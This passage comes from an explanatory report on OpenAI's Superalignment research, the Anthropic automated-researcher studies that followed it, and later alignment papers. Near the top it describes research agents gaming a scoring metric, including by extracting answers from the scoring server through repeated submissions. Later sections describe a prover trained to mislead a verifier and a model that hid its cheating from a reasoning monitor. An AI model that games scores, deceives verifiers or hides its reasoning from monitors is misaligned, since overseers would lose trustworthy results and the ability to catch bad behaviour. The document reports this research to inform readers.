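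The comparison with the human researchers was uneven. The humans spent a total of 14 person-days tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and worked for the equivalent of 100 eight-hour days. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. A score of 0.97 on such data overstates how well a method would do on new examples.

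The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the supervisor.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which models tended to be right.
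- Some trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change its prediction on one example, leave the others alone, and see whether the score went up.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Several of the tricks raise PGR even though the student has learned nothing from its supervisor. PGR is therefore a poor target for an agent optimizing only for a high score, though it is still a good measure for researchers testing whether a method works.

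In a better test of the methods, Anthropic applied two that the agents had found on the chat data to maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on coding.

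Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues identify it as one that estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, which had scored 0.78 and was not the best. They suspect they didn't get a clear enough signal from the model, because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single word. One failed attempt doesn't show that the other methods would fail, but it was the study's only test on a commercial model, and it provides no evidence that the research has made such a model safer.

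Anthropic has since used the agents on other problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had them devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours but could not revise their proposals after seeing the results.

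### How the idea reached Anthropic

OpenAI had said it wanted to contribute to the safety of other companies' models, and Anthropic worked on the same problem, using OpenAI's measure and baseline method. Anthropic didn't need anything OpenAI had kept private, because the Qwen models and the preference data were public and the paper explains the rest. Anthropic also published its own code and datasets, so other groups can build on them.

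But two of the study's five authors, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also co-written the OpenAI paper. Leike now co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to the profile *Jan Leike* from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Kirchner helped write the code that OpenAI released, and Foresight Institute's profile *Jan Kirchner* lists Kirchner as a researcher at Anthropic. When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted the announcement that the new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", and the 2026 study combines the last two of these.

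The study is therefore hard to credit to publication alone. Leike and Kirchner had worked on the original paper and probably knew of failed attempts that it left out, and Leike had planned to continue the work from the start. The university papers are better evidence that publication was enough, because none of their authors had worked on the original. Publication probably helped Leike and Kirchner too. Researchers who change employers normally can't take confidential work with them, but because OpenAI had published this problem, the two were free to keep working on it at a competitor.

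## What the team and OpenAI published afterwards

Between March and July 2024, the Superalignment team followed its December 2023 paper with a software tool and three more papers. All three papers came out after OpenAI disbanded the team in May.

### Looking inside the model

On 12 March 2024 Mossing, Bills and colleagues released *Transformer Debugger* (2024), a tool for investigating why a small language model behaves in a certain way on a particular prompt. A user can ask why the model wrote one word rather than another. The tool identifies the components that contributed, shows machine-written explanations of what activates them, and traces the connections between them. The user can also change a component while the model is running to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI made the code public and, according to InfoQ (2024), included software for running GPT-2 models and collections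 of the text that most strongly activates each component. In *William S's Shortform*, William S recalls managing the team of four whose work led to the tool, and resigning from OpenAI on 15 February, before its release.

The debugger relies partly on sparse autoencoders, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tried to make work on a model as large as GPT-4. A language model represents many concepts with overlapping patterns of activity, so a single neuron rarely means one thing. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger set of units, called latents, and describes each pattern using only a few of them. The hope is that each latent will match one recognisable concept. The June 2024 paper uses this version:

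z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_pre

Here x is the model's internal activity at one point in a text. The encoder W_enc turns x into a score for every latent, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec then rebuilds the activity as x̂, with b_pre as a learned offset. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Earlier versions had no fixed k and instead penalised large scores, which shrank the useful scores too.

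The largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens, or word fragments. Up to 90% of latents stopped responding to anything in smaller tests without precautions, but only 7% did in this autoencoder. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder therefore missed much of what separates GPT-4 from a far smaller model.

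OpenAI released the code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the latents of the GPT-2 small and GPT-4 autoencoders. Outsiders could download and experiment on only the GPT-2 autoencoders. The release still gave them more than they got with the weak-to-strong paper.

### Helping people check the model's work

The other two papers are about scalable oversight. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built almost exactly what Leike had described to Filan a year earlier, a model that points out bugs in another model's code. They called it CriticGPT and trained it in four steps:

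1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them.
3. The team trained a reward model to predict the ratings.
4. The team trained the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The first step matters most because a rater who already knows about a serious bug can easily tell whether a critique found it, and is less likely to be impressed by a critique that merely sounds expert.

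On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The figure was above 80% for inserted bugs, but most of the training data contained such bugs, so 63% is the better guide to real use. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, though McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely beat the model.

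As Filan had feared, CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, and its longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer. The critic models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. This was some evidence that raters were already missing errors, which in July 2023 the team could only predict would start to happen.

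*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, July 2024) describes a way to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, half the time with correct solutions in a helpful role and half the time with wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

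The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong one that a similar prover could devise (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, a stable outcome exists exactly when both conditions hold. Real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

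A prover trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but people working under time pressure found its solutions hard to judge. The game produced clearer solutions but gave up some accuracy, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used a small model and no human judges. This is encouraging for the team's practice of using small models in place of people. But people also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, so the same procedure also trains a model to deceive more skilfully. The procedure also needs an answer key, and the researchers left the superhuman case, where there is no key, for future work.

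Both oversight papers are harder to rerun than the interpretability work because they used GPT-4-family models, and CriticGPT's training examples came almost entirely from OpenAI's own RLHF data. Other developers gained mainly the method.

| Release | Date | Group credited | Strand | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformer Debugger* | March 2024 | Superalignment team | Automated interpretability | Code, GPT-2 software, activation data |
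| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | Superalignment Interpretability team | Automated interpretability | Code, GPT-2 small autoencoders, a viewer |
| McAleese and colleagues | June 2024 | Superalignment scalable oversight team | Scalable oversight | A description of the method |
| Kirchner and colleagues | July 2024 | Superalignment Games team | Scalable oversight | A description of the method |

Together with the December paper on generalization, these releases cover three of the five strands. None of them is mainly about the other two, robustness (the automated search for problematic behaviour) and adversarial testing. The sneaky prover comes closest to adversarial testing, since the team trained it to mislead and then measured whether the verifier caught it. But it was told to get sums wrong, and checking for that is far from testing whether OpenAI's whole set of methods would expose a model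 with bad aims of its own.

The team did not publish a second paper on weak-to-strong generalization either. Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov, the original paper's first two listed authors, presented the work in a talk posted in February 2024. By the time of the talk, Izmailov had moved to an OpenAI team that worked on reasoning.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. It described the change to Bloomberg as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts" (quoted in Hypebeast's *OpenAI Replaces Dissolved ‘Superalignment Team’ With Safety and Security Committee*, 2024).

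Kahn's Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), drew on about half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They said that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, although the team never came close to using the promised 20%. One said nobody had defined whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Altman returned days later. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for compute.

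The shortage may explain some gaps in the team's record, since one source told Kahn that it had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Departing employees also had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the equity term, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing the paperwork. The agreements did not stop anyone publishing research, but they were hard to reconcile with Leike's view that the public deserves to know how well alignment is going, because former staff are among the few people who could tell them.

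OpenAI let the team's unfinished papers come out. All three credit a Superalignment group by name and list Leike as an author, and the autoencoder paper by Gao and colleagues also lists Sutskever. According to notes in the two oversight papers, Leike did his part of the work while at OpenAI. Most of the research must predate the closure, since data collection for CriticGPT alone took several months. But some writing continued after OpenAI broke up the team, because the autoencoder paper compares its results with a study that Anthropic published on 21 May. The papers, which came out in June and July, are best counted as the team's last results, and they offer little evidence of whether OpenAI would begin new work of this kind.

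### Grants, prizes and a conference

In a talk days before the paper's December 2023 release, Burns announced that OpenAI would offer outsiders more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper over the following year, and $7 million in grants. According to a note now attached to the transcript, OpenAI moved the prize money into the grants and will no longer offer the prizes.

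The grants became the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants, which OpenAI ran with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

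OpenAI told applicants that it expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them public by the end of the grant. This was a firmer rule than any it set for its own team.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of Fast Grants recipients. Its programme page still carries only the call for applications, with a deadline of 18 February 2024. According to UVA Engineering, the University of Virginia's engineering school, the programme funded 50 of 2,700 proposals. One was a $200,000 project by Yu Meng, a computer scientist there, which includes a comparison of training data from humans with training data from AI. If OpenAI paid out the whole $10 million, the average grant was also $200,000. In *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*, Washington University in St. Louis reports that Chien-Ju Ho received $133,000 from OpenAI to study when weak human supervision can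 improve strong models. The topic and the amount fit the Fast Grants, although the university does not name the programme.

Without a list, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the other recipients published their findings. The programme may have funded a good deal of useful research, but outsiders can't trace that research to it unless the researchers mention the funding. OpenAI also planned a conference on superalignment, but there appears to be no public record that it took place.

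### Whose plan was it?

OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after July 2024, some of it by people who had been on the team. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a stronger model's written reasoning. When they trained the stronger model too hard against this monitor, it kept cheating but no longer revealed this in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find patterns inside a model that help explain why training it on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely.

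In the first paper, as in weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model oversees a stronger one, but it acts as a monitor and does not supply training labels. The second paper builds on the team's interpretability work. OpenAI does not seem to have published a direct follow-up to the December 2023 paper.

Whether such papers count depends on whose work the plan to share covered. On the narrow reading, it covered only the Superalignment team's work. The statement appears under the heading "The new team", just after an appeal for researchers to "join this effort", and the next paragraph distinguishes the team's work from OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. On this reading, the record would end in July 2024, with one tool and four papers.

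On the broad reading, the statement bound the company. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on superintelligence alignment and added, "we expect many teams to contribute". The compute was also for solving the problem, not only for the team. If several teams were going to do the work, it would be odd for the plan to cover only one of them, and odder for it to lapse because OpenAI reassigned the same people.

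The broad reading fits the text better, but it does not cover everything OpenAI publishes about safety, because the effort was about superintelligence. It covers a paper on how a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, but mostly not routine safety reports on new products. Counting later papers in OpenAI's favour also means that the plan was still in force after May 2024, and that OpenAI was still expected to say more about its roadmap.

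OpenAI has also continued to fund outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI supported with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropic donors. In February 2026, OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The contribution brought the fund's total to more than £27 million, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. OpenAI said it would have no influence on which projects were chosen.

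The public can trace this money more easily than the Fast Grants money. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals, funded 60 projects and published the full list of awardees.
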